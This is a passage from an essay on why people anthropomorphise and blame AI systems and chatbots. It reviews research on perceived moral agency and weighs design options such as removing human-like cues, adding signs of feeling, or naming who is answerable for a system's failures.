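Telling people to stop blaming machines is of little use if they can't help it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several reasons to think the habit is deeply ingrained. One is that the human mind may have evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator did little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush could be fatal. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

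Chatbots also use language, which until recently came almost entirely from people. Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind behind a chatbot's words to seeing a face in a cloud, and suggest that the impression may persist even when people know the chatbot is a machine. Some of the evidence on blame and punishment also suggests that knowledge may not be enough to change people's reactions. Many of the people who wanted to punish machines doubted that punishment would achieve anything, so they weren't simply misinformed about its effects.

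However, if people couldn't help treating a talking machine as a person, they would also feel sorry for it when someone mistreats it, and adults mostly don't. They don't always blame it either, as most of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues didn't. Many people evidently resist any urge to blame machines when they have time to think.

The amount of blame also varies. People saw far more moral agency in a Tesla than in a Roomba, and giving an AI a name and a few hobbies raised its rating for fault. Culture also affects how people see machines. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and others on animism, the belief that objects and places can have a spirit. Stronger animistic beliefs went with seeing thought but not emotion in robots among East Asian participants, and emotion but not thought among Western participants.

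Grammar may also contribute. Freire and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

These findings show that people's attitudes to machines can change, but not that people can change them at will. In most of these experiments, different groups read different descriptions. Nobody was trying to stop blaming a machine. A designer could prevent some reactions by not giving the machine a name, even though users may be unable to control those reactions themselves.

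A considered rating may also change while the immediate reaction stays the same, just as a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it's straight. A student who called Robovie a liar over twenty dollars might have agreed the next morning that a robot can't lie. Researchers could test this by having people use a chatbot that lets them down, after explaining to half of them why it can't bear them ill will. They would record people's anger during the conversation and their judgement an hour later. If the explanation changed only the later judgement, that would suggest people can correct their verdicts without changing how they first react.

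Even a feeling that nobody can avoid may be unwarranted. Many people can't help fearing harmless spiders, but they would be foolish to conclude that the spiders are dangerous.

### What should designers do?

Ladak and colleagues favour a principle from Schwitzgebel and Garza that designers should build an AI so that people attribute to it the moral agency and moral patiency it really has. This is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody is sure whether an AI has any moral patiency, and philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. In practice, designers have to choose between measures whose effects are only partly known.

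| Design choice | Likely effects | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove names, biographies and other human-like cues | less blame for the machine, perhaps more for the company; perhaps less care for the machine | Joo found more fault for an AI with a personality; Wieringa and colleagues found that a robot without emotional abilities seemed less able to feel pain | the company's share changed only when blame had to add up to 100% |
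| Add signs of feeling | more concern and more unease; perhaps more blame | Pauketat and colleagues found more concern for AIs after describing one as sentient; Gray and Wegner found unease at a computer with emotions | the link with blame comes from correlations, such as those of Ladak and colleagues |
| State who is answerable | more blame for the person or company named | Nguyen and colleagues, but only indirectly | their jurors learned that the AI couldn't be at fault, not which person or company was |

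Removing human-like cues makes most sense where a mistake can do serious harm. Ladak and colleagues advise designers of such systems not to make them excessively human-like, and to be clear about what the systems can do, how well they do it and why they make their decisions. They see no obvious downside to making a voice assistant that plays music more human-like.

The risk of people shifting blame to machines may be limited. Ladak and colleagues reasoned that it might be serious if people saw as much moral agency in an AI as in a corporation, but every AI in their survey scored well below the corporation. Designers can easily drop a chatbot's name and its professed love of hiking, but they can't remove every humanlike feature, because a chatbot has to talk.

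If machines feel nothing, a plainer design does them no harm, though users might get used to being cruel to things that respond to them. If some machines can feel, removing signs of feeling would make it easier to mistreat them without noticing. Designers therefore have reason to remove invented biographies before anything that might be evidence of a real inner state, though the two are often hard to tell apart.

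Adding signs of feeling is the least attractive option for a machine that has no feelings, because it encourages users to feel concern that can't benefit the machine. It also gives companies an easy way to exploit users, for instance with a companion app that sounds heartbroken when someone tries to cancel a subscription. And it may not work very well. Ladak and colleagues doubt that trying to raise perceived experience is an effective way to please users, because the latest chatbots scored little higher for it than older systems and inanimate objects. The robot puppy scored higher, perhaps because it was so lifelike. Ladak and colleagues expect designers to have more success changing how much agency people see.

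An advantage of stating who is answerable is that nobody needs to know whether the machine can feel. A hiring program could come with a notice that the employer answers for every rejection and will reconsider it on request. The notice has to name someone, because when Nguyen and colleagues told jurors only that an AI can't bear fault, some of them shifted its fault to the victim or the user. A notice saying only that the AI is not responsible could therefore be worse than no notice.

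A company could also abuse such a notice by naming the customer. Sparrow's objection to blaming the commanding officer applies here, since naming someone in advance doesn't give them control over what the machine does. A notice can settle who has to explain a failure and pay for it, which is often what the victim needs most, but it can't make that person morally guilty.

There are good reasons to leave people's attitudes alone. In the free ratings collected by Joo and by Dawtry and Callan, people who blamed a machine more didn't blame the humans less, so misplaced blame may often do no harm. People who swear at a chatbot are also not taking their anger out on a call-centre worker. The companies that would redesign these products have an interest in where the blame goes, so it would be naive to trust them to manage their customers' anger impartially. And if machines turn out to have feelings,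 a campaign to make people colder towards them will look like a bad mistake.

Véliz gives the best reason to intervene anyway. If blame falls on algorithms, the people who build and use them have less reason to be careful. Even a few jurors like the one who blamed the AI, rather than the company, for deleting a shop's data could cost a shopkeeper a good deal of money.

How much designers do should depend on the stakes. For systems that screen job applicants, give medical advice or drive cars, there is a strong case for naming who is answerable and leaving out the invented personality. There is little evidence that these measures would shift blame, but they are easy to take and would be worthwhile for clarity alone. A kitchen assistant can keep its name, because getting the oven timer wrong does little harm.
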